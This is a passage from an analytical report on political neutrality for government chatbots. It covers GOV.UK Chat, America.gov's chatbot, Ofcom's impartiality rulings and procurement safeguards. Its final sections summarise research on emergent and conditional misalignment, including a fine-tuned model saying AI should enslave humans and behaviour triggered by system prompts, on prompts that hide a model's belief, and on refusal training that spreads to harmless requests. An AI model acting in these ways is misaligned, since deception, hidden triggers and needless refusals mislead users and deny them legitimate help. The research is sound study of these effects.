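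Due weight has two weaknesses as a rule for chatbots. Somebody has to choose the reliable sources, which may share a political outlook, and people and models applying the same definition of neutrality reach different verdicts. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, four language models used a definition based on Wikipedia's policy to rate articles on 1,394 politicians. All four, including Grok, rated xAI's Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Overall, they labeled 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's as biased. But Claude rated only 25 percent of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent neutral.

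Proportional weighting works well for factual claims, where weight should follow the evidence, and for deciding which views to mention. But it is a poor limit on how well a model explains the moral positions it includes. A chatbot can explain each significant view fairly and then state that 68 percent of Americans support same-sex marriage, which conveys the balance of opinion more accurately than the length of a paragraph does.

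### What an official chatbot may say about official policy

Like a civil servant, an agency's chatbot serves a government with policies to promote. Britain's Civil Service Code requires officials to serve the government of the day whatever their own politics, and to behave so that a future government of another party could trust them. It also forbids them from knowingly misleading others or ignoring inconvenient facts when giving advice. An official who is impartial in this sense may explain and carry out a policy but not campaign for it.

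The same line would work for a chatbot. If a government raises the minimum wage, its chatbot may state the new rate and give ministers' reasons, as long as it attributes them. It may say that the government expects the increase to reduce poverty, but it needs evidence to say that the increase will do so. If a citizen asks about jobs, the chatbot should report the official estimate of losses, even if ministers would prefer that it didn't. It may decline to say whether the opposition has a better plan.

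The British government's chatbot mostly avoids these questions. The Government Digital Service launched GOV.UK Chat in its phone app on 14 May 2026. The service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release in March, and that demand was strongest for answers on tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

GOV.UK Chat searches official web pages for passages relevant to a question, and one of Anthropic's Claude models writes an answer from them. The model's instructions are to ignore its training data, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a 2025 record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If the published guidance doesn't fully answer the question, the chatbot gives a partial answer or none. The model then checks each draft answer for material the service is meant to exclude, including "political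 rhetoric", according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. The detailed rules are in a private repository, so outsiders can't see what counts as rhetoric.

Booth (2024), in *Government website gets a chatbot helper, but beware of 'hallucinations'*, found that an early version of the chatbot refused to say whether Rishi Sunak was better than Keir Starmer, and a civil servant would have refused too. It also would not explain the corporation tax regime. The second refusal is much harder to defend, because the government was testing the service on businesses.

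Tying a chatbot to official pages builds in deference to the government. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists "factual accuracy" among its test criteria and defines it as checking every fact against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeated an official mistake would pass. This hardly matters for the price of a passport, where the government's page is the authority, but it would matter a great deal if someone asked whether a policy had worked, because the government would be judging its own performance. GOV.UK Chat is restricted to practical guidance, which keeps this problem small for now.

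### When the president is wrong, or the president changes

A more direct test came in the United States on 29 September 2026, when the federal government launched a chatbot on America.gov. The chatbot soon contradicted President Trump on subjects such as the 2020 election, which he falsely says he won. Within about two days it stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's New Government AI Chatbot Has Awkward Habit* (2026) also reported the change. The chatbot continued to correct some of Trump's other claims.

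Neither report establishes who made the change or why, though some people speculated that the administration had interfered. The speed of the change suggests a new system prompt or filter, since retraining a model usually takes longer. The chatbot became evasive but not outright deferential, since it did not start claiming that Trump had won. Its silence was still useful to the president. Under the British code, an official could not mislead a citizen about an election result to spare a minister embarrassment.

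Deferring to official positions becomes a bigger problem when power changes hands. In June 2024 the US surgeon general issued an advisory that called gun violence a public health crisis. In March 2025 the new administration removed it from the health department's website. A chatbot that answered only from current federal pages would have lost the advisory and its figures on deaths, even though the figures were just as accurate as before. A change of administration justifies updating the chatbot's description of policy, but not its death figures.

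A chatbot's answers about current policy should change with the government, and GOV.UK Chat handles this sensibly. Its index updates whenever a department publishes or revises a page, so a new government's policies reach the chatbot without retraining. The website also labels many older policy pages as the work of an earlier government, and a chatbot that quotes one should repeat the label. Historical facts and statistics should come from a more stable source that incoming ministers can't edit, such as an archive or an independent statistics office.

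Training an official position into a model is much riskier. The current order names DEI as a dogma, and a later president could revoke the order or name a different doctrine. A supplier that had trained its model to suit the earlier administration would then have to retrain it. Until it did, everyone using the model, inside or outside government, would get the previous administration's views.

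## Who decides what is controversial: the British broadcasting rules

British law requires television and radio to be impartial about political controversy, so someone has to decide which subjects are controversial. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has been mainly responsible for this for more than twenty years, and it publishes its reasons when it finds a breach. Its recent disputes, mostly over the news channel GB News, show how much depends on these decisions. They also suggest that the decisions are fairer when the regulator is independent, publishes its reasons and can be challenged in court, though they remain political.

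### The Act and the Code

Under the Communications Act 2003, Ofcom must ensure that news is duly impartial and duly accurate. It must also ensure that other programmes are duly impartial when they cover political or industrial controversy or current public policy. Baxter (2023), Ofcom's director of standards, summarised both duties in a talk. Parliament left the detailed rules to Ofcom, which put them in Section Five of its Broadcasting Code.

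Ofcom defines a matter of political or industrial controversy as an issue on which "politicians, industry and/or the media are in debate". A matter of current public policy only has to relate to a policy that a public body is discussing or has already decided, so the minimum wage would count even if every party in Parliament supported the current rate. This is a sensible precaution, since a policy that all parties support can still be a bad one.

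Stricter rules apply to "major" matters, which, according to the Code, vary with events but are generally of national, and often international, importance. Ofcom adds in slides on the rules that they are likely to be "of the moment". The matters it has treated as major include immigration and asylum, economic policy before a Budget, the conflict in the Donbas region of Ukraine and the protests in Hong Kong, according to the *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026) that the campaign group Good Law Project wrote for a court case against Ofcom.

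| | Ordinary matter | Major matter |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | A political or industrial debate, or a public policy | The same, if it is of national or international importance |
| Where the balance must appear | In the programme, or over a series taken as a whole | In the programme, or in "clearly linked and timely" programmes |
| Which views | Other viewpoints, adequately represented, if a presenter gives an opinion | An appropriately wide range of significant views, each given due weight |

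A licence holder may not broadcast its own opinions on any of these matters, but its presenters may give theirs outside the news. A channel's owner therefore can't use it to campaign for lower taxes, but can hire a presenter who supports them.

### What "due" adds

"Due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or include every argument. How much balance they need depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. Ofcom has also advised, in older guidance, that a news story doesn't always need an alternative viewpoint. For example, a report on a vaccine can be duly impartial without an interview with someone who thinks it causes autism. The BBC's climate coverage shows that editors do not always use this freedom.

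The word "due" in "due impartiality" makes the standard fairer but less predictable. An editor can count the minutes given to each side, but has to guess what Ofcom will consider appropriate. A chatbot contract could likewise require more balance from a tool that explains public policy than from one that books driving tests. It would need worked examples so that suppliers don't have to guess.

A broadcaster can also achieve balance across several programmes if they are editorially linked, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and aim at a similar audience. For example, a host could argue against a higher minimum wage on Monday if someone argued for it in a linked programme on Thursday.

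The limits of this freedom became clear when RT, a Russian state channel, challenged Ofcom's findings that it had breached the impartiality rules in 2018. RT argued that its viewers already knew the British government's position from other media. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the High Court rejected this argument in 2020 because the Act places the duty on "the person providing the service". Another law firm, Wiggin, reports that when RT appealed, Sir Geoffrey Vos noted that neither the Act nor the Code expressly required Ofcom to consider RT's own unlinked programmes either.

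Balancing views over time would work badly for a chatbot, since each citizen sees only one conversation. The reasoning in the RT ruling suits chatbots better. By that reasoning, a supplier should not be able to defend a slanted answer by pointing out that citizens can find the other side online.

### How a complaint proceeds

Viewers can complain to Ofcom about any programme, although complaints about the BBC normally go to the BBC first. Ofcom then assesses whether the complaint raises a potentially substantive issue, considering how serious and extensive the problem is. If it does, Ofcom investigates, asks the broadcaster for comments and publishes a decision; otherwise, it lists the case in its bulletin as "assessed, not pursued". Ofcom can sanction a serious breach with anything from an order not to repeat the programme to a fine or the loss of the licence, according to Prolific North's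 *GB News to challenge Ofcom Rishi Sunak ‘People’s Forum’ impartiality ruling*. Both the broadcaster and a complainant can ask the High Court to review the decision.

The number of complaints doesn't decide the outcome. Ofcom groups all the complaints about one programme into a single case. In July 2026 it did this with 12,315 complaints about *Alex Armstrong Tonight*, a GB News programme, and it published the result five weeks later. Grouping complaints protects broadcasters against organised campaigns like those American political parties ran under the Fairness Doctrine, though a large campaign still attracts attention.

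### Politicians as presenters

Rule 5.3 bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless there is an exceptional editorial reason. The channel GB News has hired several politicians to present current affairs programmes, including Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, and Jacob Rees-Mogg, a former Conservative minister. In 2023, while he was still an MP, Rees-Mogg twice briefly interrupted his programme with breaking news, either reading it out or questioning a reporter about it. In March 2024 Ofcom found that both episodes and three other GB News programmes had broken the rules.

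GB News challenged the two decisions on Rees-Mogg and won in February 2025. As Wiggin's *Politicians presenting the news* explains, Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that a programme can't be both a news programme and a current affairs programme, so Rule 5.3 did not apply to a current affairs programme that briefly carried news. According to GB News, she also found that Ofcom had read its general rule on impartial news too broadly and should have paid more attention to context. The law firm CMS notes in *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News’ judicial review* that Ofcom had never lost such a case before.

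Ofcom did not reinvestigate the two programmes, and in March 2025 it withdrew the other three breach decisions (Ofcom, 2025). The question concerned the left as well as the right. Ofcom's note on the consequences included a programme that David Lammy, a Labour politician, had presented on the radio station LBC (Ofcom, 2025).

Under the ruling, a politician could not read a news bulletin but could read the same sentences in a programme labelled as opinion. Ofcom proposed to close this gap by extending Rule 5.3 to news in any type of programme. Broadcasters objected that this would be a "de facto ban" on politicians as presenters (Tobitt, 2025, *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters*). In October 2025 Ofcom left the rule unchanged and issued new guidance that defined "politician" more clearly.

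Politicians may therefore still present current affairs programmes unless they are standing in an election that is under way or about to begin. Ministers may change this. Andy Burnham's government said in October 2026 that it was "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters, according to *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026).

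### The prime minister and the missing second programme

On 12 February 2024, with an election due within the year, GB News broadcast *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, in which Rishi Sunak took questions from a studio audience for an hour. Ofcom received 547 complaints, according to The Anglo-Celt's *GB News loses High Court bid to block Ofcom sanction*, and opened an investigation within days. In May it found a breach, because Sunak had a "mostly uncontested platform" to promote his government's record. In October it fined the channel £100,000 for what it called a serious and repeated breach, and ordered it to broadcast a statement of the findings.

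GB News argued that Sunak's programme was to be the first in a series with party leaders. Labour put its appearance on hold after Ofcom announced the investigation, so in the channel's view Ofcom had helped cause the imbalance it then punished. Collins Rice, the judge who had ruled for GB News in 2025, rejected its challenge on 4 December 2026. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) quotes her as saying "There was no plan B". She also refused permission to challenge the fine, as Crane (2026) reports in *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*. GB News is considering an appeal.

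The judge's reasoning is convincing. GB News could have met the rule without Labour's cooperation, so the opposition could not have put it in breach simply by refusing an invitation. The presenter could have put opposing arguments to Sunak, or the channel could have arranged a linked programme with other critics of the government. Stanley (2026), in *A fine old mess*, points out that the channel had confirmed no similar programme with any other leader when Sunak's aired.

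GB News has a better point about timing. A regulator that investigates before a series is complete can discourage the remaining guests from appearing. Ofcom might have asked the channel what it planned to air, and when, before announcing an investigation. Chatbot testers also have to choose when to judge, since a single reply can look one-sided when the next would have supplied the other view.

### One subject or several?

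The dispute most directly relevant to who decides what counts as controversial concerns Talk, a broadcaster that was then on television and now streams online. In July 2025 Good Law Project and nearly 21,800 of its supporters complained about 11 Talk programmes in which hosts and guests attacked transgender people or policies that favour them.

Ofcom rejected the complaints in September and gave brief reasons only when Good Law Project asked. In November it withdrew its decisions. Byline Times (2026) reports that Ofcom thought its approach to major matters needed "reconsideration". In March 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into one programme, cleared the other ten again and published its reasons. It had concluded that these programmes dealt with matters of controversy and public policy, but not with *major* ones, so it did not apply the stricter rules.

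Good Law Project argues that transgender issues are plainly major. They have reached the Supreme Court, every large party took a position on them at the 2024 election, and four national newspapers published about 17,000 articles on them in just over five years. Ofcom replies that "trans issues" is not a well-defined term and that each programme dealt with something narrower, such as police searches or training for midwives. Good Law Project answers that a regulator could make any large subject seem minor by dividing it into enough narrow topics. In 2023 Ofcom treated small boats, asylum housing and the deportation of foreign criminals as parts of one major matter, immigration.

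The comparison with immigration is Good Law Project's best argument. Ofcom may have good reasons for treating the two subjects differently, but the lack of "a well-defined term" isn't one of them, since immigration policy is no better defined. The same problem arose when the FCC and NBC disagreed over whether a film was about some bad pension plans or about private pensions in general. In both cases, whoever described the subject largely decided which obligations applied.

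A broad description of a matter can make the rules less strict. The Act requires impartiality on each major matter separately, so a programme about immigration can't make up for a biased one about tax. If "trans issues" were a single matter, a broadcaster could more easily argue that a sympathetic programme about healthcare balanced a hostile one about changing rooms.

Within about a year, Ofcom received requests from one side to treat the question as more important and from the other to treat it as closed. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex. In June GB News asked Ofcom to confirm that the meaning of these words was now "a settled matter". Ofcom refused, because the court had interpreted one statute and had expressly declined to rule on the wider public argument.

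In November 2026 a judge allowed Good Law Project's case to proceed on three of its four grounds. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) describes three grounds, which concern offensive material, misrepresented facts and presenters who repeat their views. The ground about major matters isn't among them, so the judge probably refused permission on it. If so, Ofcom's judgment about what is major will stand, at least for now.

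Ofcom holds that a false statement in an opinion programme does not break the rule against misrepresenting views and facts as long as the programme remains duly impartial. It fears that policing every exaggeration would restrict free debate. That is reasonable for a live argument between guests, but it would be a poor rule for a government chatbot, which has no free speech of its own to protect and which citizens consult for facts.

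### Too lax and too strict

Many former regulators and journalists think Ofcom lets GB News do as it likes. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, argues that the channel barely attempts to represent both sides and that Ofcom excuses this by calling its programmes current affairs rather than news. Stewart Purvis, a former ITN and Ofcom executive, and Chris Banatvala, Ofcom's founding director of standards, analysed a week of the channel's evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects covered were news events of the day. The think tank Demos gathered evidence from 37 media regulators and found that, besides Britain, only Iceland and Malta had serving politicians presenting news or current affairs.

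The week's analysis shows that the programmes discuss the news, but so do newspaper opinion columns, and discussing the news doesn't necessarily make something a news programme. Barnett is also too quick to call the distinction an invention with no basis in law, since the Act sets separate duties for news and for other programmes. His stronger point is that both duties require impartiality. Even if calling a programme current affairs allows a politician to present it, the programme still can't give only one side.

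Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, unintentionally helped these critics in October 2026. When an MP told a parliamentary committee that Purvis and others thought the regulator too lenient, Cheshire encouraged Purvis and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of *The Guardian*, to set up a left-wing version of GB News. He may have been joking, but under the RT ruling each broadcaster has to be impartial in its own output, so a second biased channel would not bring the first into compliance.

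The reliance on complaints is another weakness. The New World, a magazine, had 20 journalists assess 15 hours of GB News from January 2026. It reported many breaches of impartiality, yet the flagship evening programmes had drawn almost no complaints. The magazine has strong opinions of its own, so its verdict calls for some caution, but loyal audiences rarely complain about hearing opinions they share. Likewise, a chatbot user who likes a slanted reply won't report it.

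Critics who find Ofcom too strict start with the 2025 judgment. Spiked's *Ofcom’s vendetta against GB News has got to stop* (2025) presents the Rees-Mogg decisions as an attack on free speech over two short interruptions. The court did find that Ofcom had punished a broadcaster for something the rules did not forbid. A broadcaster that can't tell from the text what a rule means has to avoid anything it might forbid, and the fear of a "de facto ban" shows that companies besides GB News worried about this. Viewers also have far more choice than they did when Parliament first required impartiality, and nobody has to watch GB News, whose politics are obvious.

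Ofcom seems to have been too lax about one-sided opinion programmes, where its duty under the Act is fairly clear. It also seems to have been too strict about politicians reading news flashes, where its own rule was unclear. More precise rules would partly address both complaints, but they would not settle whether a channel like GB News should exist, which is what many people on each side really disagree about.

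### Coverage and trust

There is little direct evidence that the British rules suppress coverage of controversial subjects. GB News covers them heavily in the evenings, and its chief executive has said that *People's Forum* will return in 2027. The Labour programme that never happened is a loss, but it is only one case. Nobody has compared similar British channels with and without the rules, and self-censorship is as hard to observe in Britain as it was in America.

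The rules may affect the kind of coverage more than the amount. Stephen Cushion and Justin Lewis, of Cardiff University, studied television news during the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Broadcasters covered the campaign heavily, but often achieved balance by setting one side's statistics against the other's, with little independent checking. Viewers therefore got rather little help in judging the claims, which resembles verdict avoidance in a model.

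Ofcom maintains that due impartiality benefits broadcasting as a whole, and cites research in which audiences said that impartial and accurate news was important to them. This research doesn't show that the rules make people trust the news they get. Surveys by the Reuters Institute at Oxford regularly find that more Britons trust the main broadcasters than the popular newspapers, which have no duty of impartiality. But the *Financial Times* has no such duty either and scores close to the broadcasters, while GB News is subject to the rules and scores much lower. Reputations built over decades probably explain more of these differences in trust than the Code does.

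### Who judges the BBC?

A dispute at the BBC in November 2025 showed how an argument about bias can become an argument about the people who judge it. The *Daily Telegraph* published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee. Among other criticisms, he objected that the documentary series *Panorama* had joined two parts of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, spoken almost an hour apart, so that they sounded like one call to march on the Capitol and fight. The BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned within days, and its chair apologised for the edit.

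Few people defended the edit, but there was disagreement about who was entitled to draw wider conclusions from it. Prescott's supporters thought that BBC managers had been judging their own work and ignoring warnings. His critics suspected a political campaign and pointed to Robbie Gibb, a member of the BBC's board and its standards committee who had been communications director for a Conservative prime minister. Because an outside judge may be politically motivated and an inside one has an interest in the verdict, the practical remedy is to publish the evidence. Anyone could compare the *Panorama* edit with the full speech without having to trust Prescott or the BBC.

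### The choice of subjects as a political choice

Critics of neutrality rules often argue that deciding which subjects need neutrality is itself political. They reason that the decision changes what speakers must do, that there is no neutral test for choosing the subjects, and that every choice favours some political camps over others.

British broadcasters have different duties depending on whether a matter is designated ordinary or major. The choice of subjects also matters for AI models, because a rule against slant can cover every subject but nobody can test them all. An agency that writes 200 test questions is choosing which kinds of slant it will find, and a supplier will pay most attention to those.

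Anyone can check whether politicians are debating an issue or whether a public body has a policy on it, so Ofcom's basic definition leaves it fairly little freedom, and the claim that no neutral test exists is too strong. Ofcom exercises most of its discretion in deciding how broadly to describe a subject and whether it is important enough to be major. But a test based on debate lets politicians make a settled fact controversial by disputing it. Under Ofcom's definition, the result of the 2020 American election would be a matter of controversy, and only the word "due" in "due impartiality" would keep a programme from having to treat both accounts as equals.

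Whether the choice of controversial subjects favours one camp depends on who is speaking about them. If Ofcom had classified transgender issues as major, Talk's hosts would have had to include a wider range of views, but so would the makers of a sympathetic documentary on another channel. The burden is heaviest for whoever makes the most one-sided programmes on the subject at the time. The effect is easier to see in a test for models. Suppose an agency asks 90 questions about race and gender and 10 about taxes and regulation. Even if every question is fair, a model that leans left on race and gender will do badly, while one that leans right on taxes and regulation will lose very few marks.

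The argument is right that the choice is political in the sense that it has political effects. But that doesn't mean the choice must be partisan, or that every way of making it is equally bad. Judges' rulings on election law also have political effects, and it still matters a great deal whether the judges are independent and give reasons.

### Four ways to limit the chooser

An independent regulator keeps individual decisions away from ministers. Ofcom ruled against a programme that starred a sitting prime minister, which a government department might have hesitated to do. Its independence is limited, since ministers appoint its chair and can propose new laws when they dislike the results. Ofcom can also make mistakes, as the 2025 judgment showed, but it is still a considerable improvement on letting an interested party decide.

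A published list of subjects, with reasons, would make the rules easier to follow. Ofcom has no such list because major matters change with events, so broadcasters have to infer its approach from past decisions. Reasons are more useful than the list itself. Good Law Project could not effectively challenge Ofcom's treatment of the Talk programmes until Ofcom explained it, and the explanation exposed the awkward contrast with immigration. An agency that tests models could publish its subjects but keep the exact questions secret until after the test, so that developers can't simply train for them.

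Opinion surveys could take the selection away from officials altogether. A simple rule would count a question as contested if

min(a, b) ≥ 20%,

where a and b are the shares of the public on each side. Same-sex marriage would have qualified in 1996, when opponents far outnumbered supporters, and it would still qualify today. But marriage between black and white people would have failed in 1958, when hardly any Americans approved, so a model could have treated disapproval as beyond dispute. The legitimacy of the 2020 election would pass, because Republican doubters alone were enough to reach the threshold. Surveys measure disagreement well, but they don't separate values from facts or notice a good argument that few people have heard. Someone also has to write the questions, and even Stray and colleagues, who let the public judge neutrality, first had to pick 20 controversies.

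A court can correct a regulator that misreads its own rules. Ofcom has lost one case against GB News and won another before the same judge, which suggests that the check is real. But courts mostly review whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one, and they are slow. The judgment came nearly three years after the Sunak programme, and the election that made the programme sensitive took place in July 2024. A developer would have replaced its model several times in that time.

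### Safeguards for buying a model

The American federal rules for AI have few of these protections. The last column of the table is a proposal for a purchasing system that borrows the useful parts of the British broadcasting rules.

| | British broadcasting | US federal purchasing | A fairer purchasing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topics | Complainants pick the programme, and Ofcom decides what it was about | The government | A body independent of the buying agency, using published criteria |
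| Who sees the tests | Anyone can watch the programme and read a breach decision | The government, which need not generally disclose its benchmarks | Everyone sees the topics beforehand, and the questions, replies and scores afterwards |
| Who can appeal | The broadcaster or a complainant, in the High Court | The supplier, through ordinary contract disputes | Suppliers and users, first to a quick review panel and then to a court |
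| Who can be penalised | The broadcaster | The supplier | The supplier for its model, and the agency for its own instructions |

The independent body is the hardest part to create. An agency's inspector general may not be independent enough, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be harder for a president to control. It could invite people of different parties to propose topics and publish its reasons for including or rejecting each one. The resulting list would still have political effects, but a supplier or a citizen could see them and object.

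Publishing the questions after each test would mean writing new ones every time, but that would cost little compared with a broadcasting inquiry. Publication would let outsiders check whether the graders marked down an accurate answer, and suppliers could see why they lost marks and fix the particular fault.

Ofcom's treatment of the Sunak fine is also worth copying. It agreed not to enforce the sanction until the court case had ended, and GB News stayed on the air throughout. Under GSA's final clause, an agency can suspend a model at any time, so a supplier may lose its business long before anyone decides whether the complaint was justified. An agency needs the power to turn off a chatbot that is telling people falsehoods, but it could still be required to give written reasons within a few days, and the review panel could be required to decide within a few weeks.

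The largest gap in the American rules concerns the buyer's own conduct. Executive Order 14319 gives agencies remedies against suppliers but gives nobody a remedy against an agency that writes a slanted system prompt. Ofcom, by contrast, can fine the BBC, a public body, for breaching impartiality rules. When the chatbot on America.gov stopped answering some questions about past elections, a test of the supplier's original model would probably have missed the change. Testers should therefore examine the chatbot that citizens use, with the agency's instructions and filters in place, and report separately on what the supplier built and what the agency added.

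## Whether the effects stay within politics and government use

A developer who trains a model to pass an agency's test of political neutrality is changing a system that also answers questions about drug doses and tenancy law, and that schools, companies and foreign governments may use. Experiments make it plausible that political training will affect answers on other subjects, and suggest that developers can limit this. Other customers are likely to be affected wherever suppliers sell agencies the same model they sell everyone else, though there is little evidence that government procurement drove the changes companies have made so far.

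### Why narrow training can have broad effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. It adjusts numbers that the model uses for every subject, so the change may also affect answers on subjects the examples don't cover. If a supplier fine-tunes a model on 1,000 political questions, each answered by listing both sides, the model could learn to list both sides on politics, to list both sides whenever people disagree, or never to give a verdict. All three habits fit the examples equally well, but they lead to different answers when a patient asks whether a statin is worth taking.

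The best-known demonstration is in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, with answers whose code contained undisclosed security holes. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the code's apparent purpose also mattered.

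Researchers call this emergent misalignment and disagree about its cause, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes as contested. One account is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text and fine-tuning makes one of them more prominent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat the model like a person and looks for the cause in the training data. Hedging could spread under either account, but neither predicts by how much.

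The effect is also less general than its reputation suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it on GPT-4o, with a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models and never in 6. The two models that showed it consistently were very large, so the result offers little reassurance to agencies that buy large models.

### From economics to everything else

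An experiment on economics comes much closer to what a neutrality mandate might cause. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 economics questions and had a model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective, in dry prose that named no parties or politicians. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. The copies answered questions on other subjects, from criminal justice to holiday plans, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On average, the right-leaning copy moved 0.186 to the right and the left-leaning copy 0.168 to the left.

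The copy trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications. It could also mean that GPT-4.1 started out left of centre, in which case many supporters of a mandate would welcome the change. Either way, training on balanced answers about one subject changed the answers on others.

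Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data only partly reduced the shift. The left-leaning copy kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning copy stayed significantly shifted in two of ten categories. The size of the effect depends on the test and the model. On an outside test based on opinion surveys, the partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 for the right-leaning copy and to 0.07 for the left-leaning one. A smaller model from Google shifted much less than GPT-4.1.

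In another of the results, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on just 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant who explains individual problems in structural terms, moved it left by 0.152. An agency that fine-tunes its own models could therefore give one a political lean by training it on a staff manual.

Political associations in the data do not always have this effect. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes training one copy of a Qwen model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer southern ones. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but neither clearly did on nine political questions.

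Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a way to estimate how far a habit will spread. They trained five models to give unsafe advice, or to flatter users, on a single subject, and counted how often the habit appeared on that subject and on others. The results roughly fit

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in is the share of answers that show the habit on the trained subject, p_out is the share on another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The slope β measures how strongly the habit carries over. Flattery carried over almost completely, so models trained to flatter people who asked about law did it about as often with people who asked about finance or sport. Unsafe advice spread less.

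If hedging spreads between topics the way flattery does, a model that hedges on 80 percent of political questions will hedge on about 80 percent of medical ones. If the line relating the two rates instead had α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, values invented for illustration, the model would hedge on 47 percent of medical questions. Nobody seems to have measured this line for political hedging. Gentler training would not necessarily help, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that adjusting settings such as the learning rate reduced the spread mainly by weakening the trained behavior itself. Training only a model's last few layers limited the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery.

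Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits in three models. When they strengthened one trait, the others typically moved about a quarter as far. Some of the side effects were strange. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests. None of the traits was political. One was certainty, which runs from hedging to overconfidence, but the standard procedure trained models towards more certainty, whereas a nervous supplier would train them towards hedging.

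### Training a model to refuse political requests

Among political habits, refusal has the most direct evidence. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 40,000 requests for political manipulation or propaganda, each paired with a refusal. They wanted the model to keep answering ordinary political questions. Its refusal rate for manipulative requests rose from 9 to 85 percent.

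They then gave it XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The original model refused 5 of them, while the trained one refused 185.

| Training data | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 2% |
| Political refusals only | 74% |
| Refusals plus harmless prompts answered by another model | 15% or 25% |
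| Refusals plus harmless prompts answered by Qwen3-8B itself | 5% or 4% |

The researchers generated the refusals in several ways, so the last two rows have two figures each, and those figures are not strictly comparable with the 74 percent. The pattern is still clear enough for a developer to act on. A model trained only on refusals learns to refuse far too much, and adding several thousand examples of good answers largely prevents this.

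The same remedy worked within politics. Adding about 5,000 examples of acceptable political requests that resembled the forbidden, manipulative ones cut the refusal rate for such acceptable requests from 33 to 4 percent. The refusal rate for manipulative requests fell only from 92 to 88 percent.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to refuse or hedge on politics and then measured its answers on medicine, law or ethics. XSTest isn't organised by field, and it counts refusals but not hedging. The fear that political caution will spread to the answers a model gives doctors or lawyers is reasonable but apparently untested.

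An inexpensive experiment could test whether training on political answers affects answers in other fields. A researcher could train one copy of a model on political answers that avoid a conclusion and another on balanced political answers that reach one, then have experts score both copies' answers to several hundred medical and legal questions. The comparison matters because the effects outside politics can also be improvements. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, training that rewarded balance and substance together made a model value the lives of different groups more equally.

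### What a system prompt does differently

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so its influence ends when someone deletes it. Until then, it can still affect traits it doesn't target. Hunter and colleagues found that prompts shifted other traits by about the same fraction as training did, and often shifted the same ones.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, wrote system prompts that described a model as believing a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief. They asked the model general political questions and used a statistical test to compare its replies with those it gave under a neutral prompt. Across three models, the test detected 185 of 186 biased prompts. The test can't identify what changed, and even typing errors in a prompt can trigger it, but an agency could use it to find out that a supplier had altered something.

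Graham and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning by putting five of their slanted economics answers into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1. This produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had produced on economics, but much less of the shift on other subjects, especially for the right-leaning answers. An agency that wants a neutral chatbot for one purpose therefore has good reason to try a prompt before paying for training.

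A system prompt can also trigger behavior learned in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. These models looked normal in standard tests but misbehaved when a system prompt mentioned coding. A supplier's published scores could likewise miss behavior that appears only under an agency's instructions.

### Grok in July 2025

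xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to users on the social network X, showed in public how much a few lines of instructions can do. In May 2025 it had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts.

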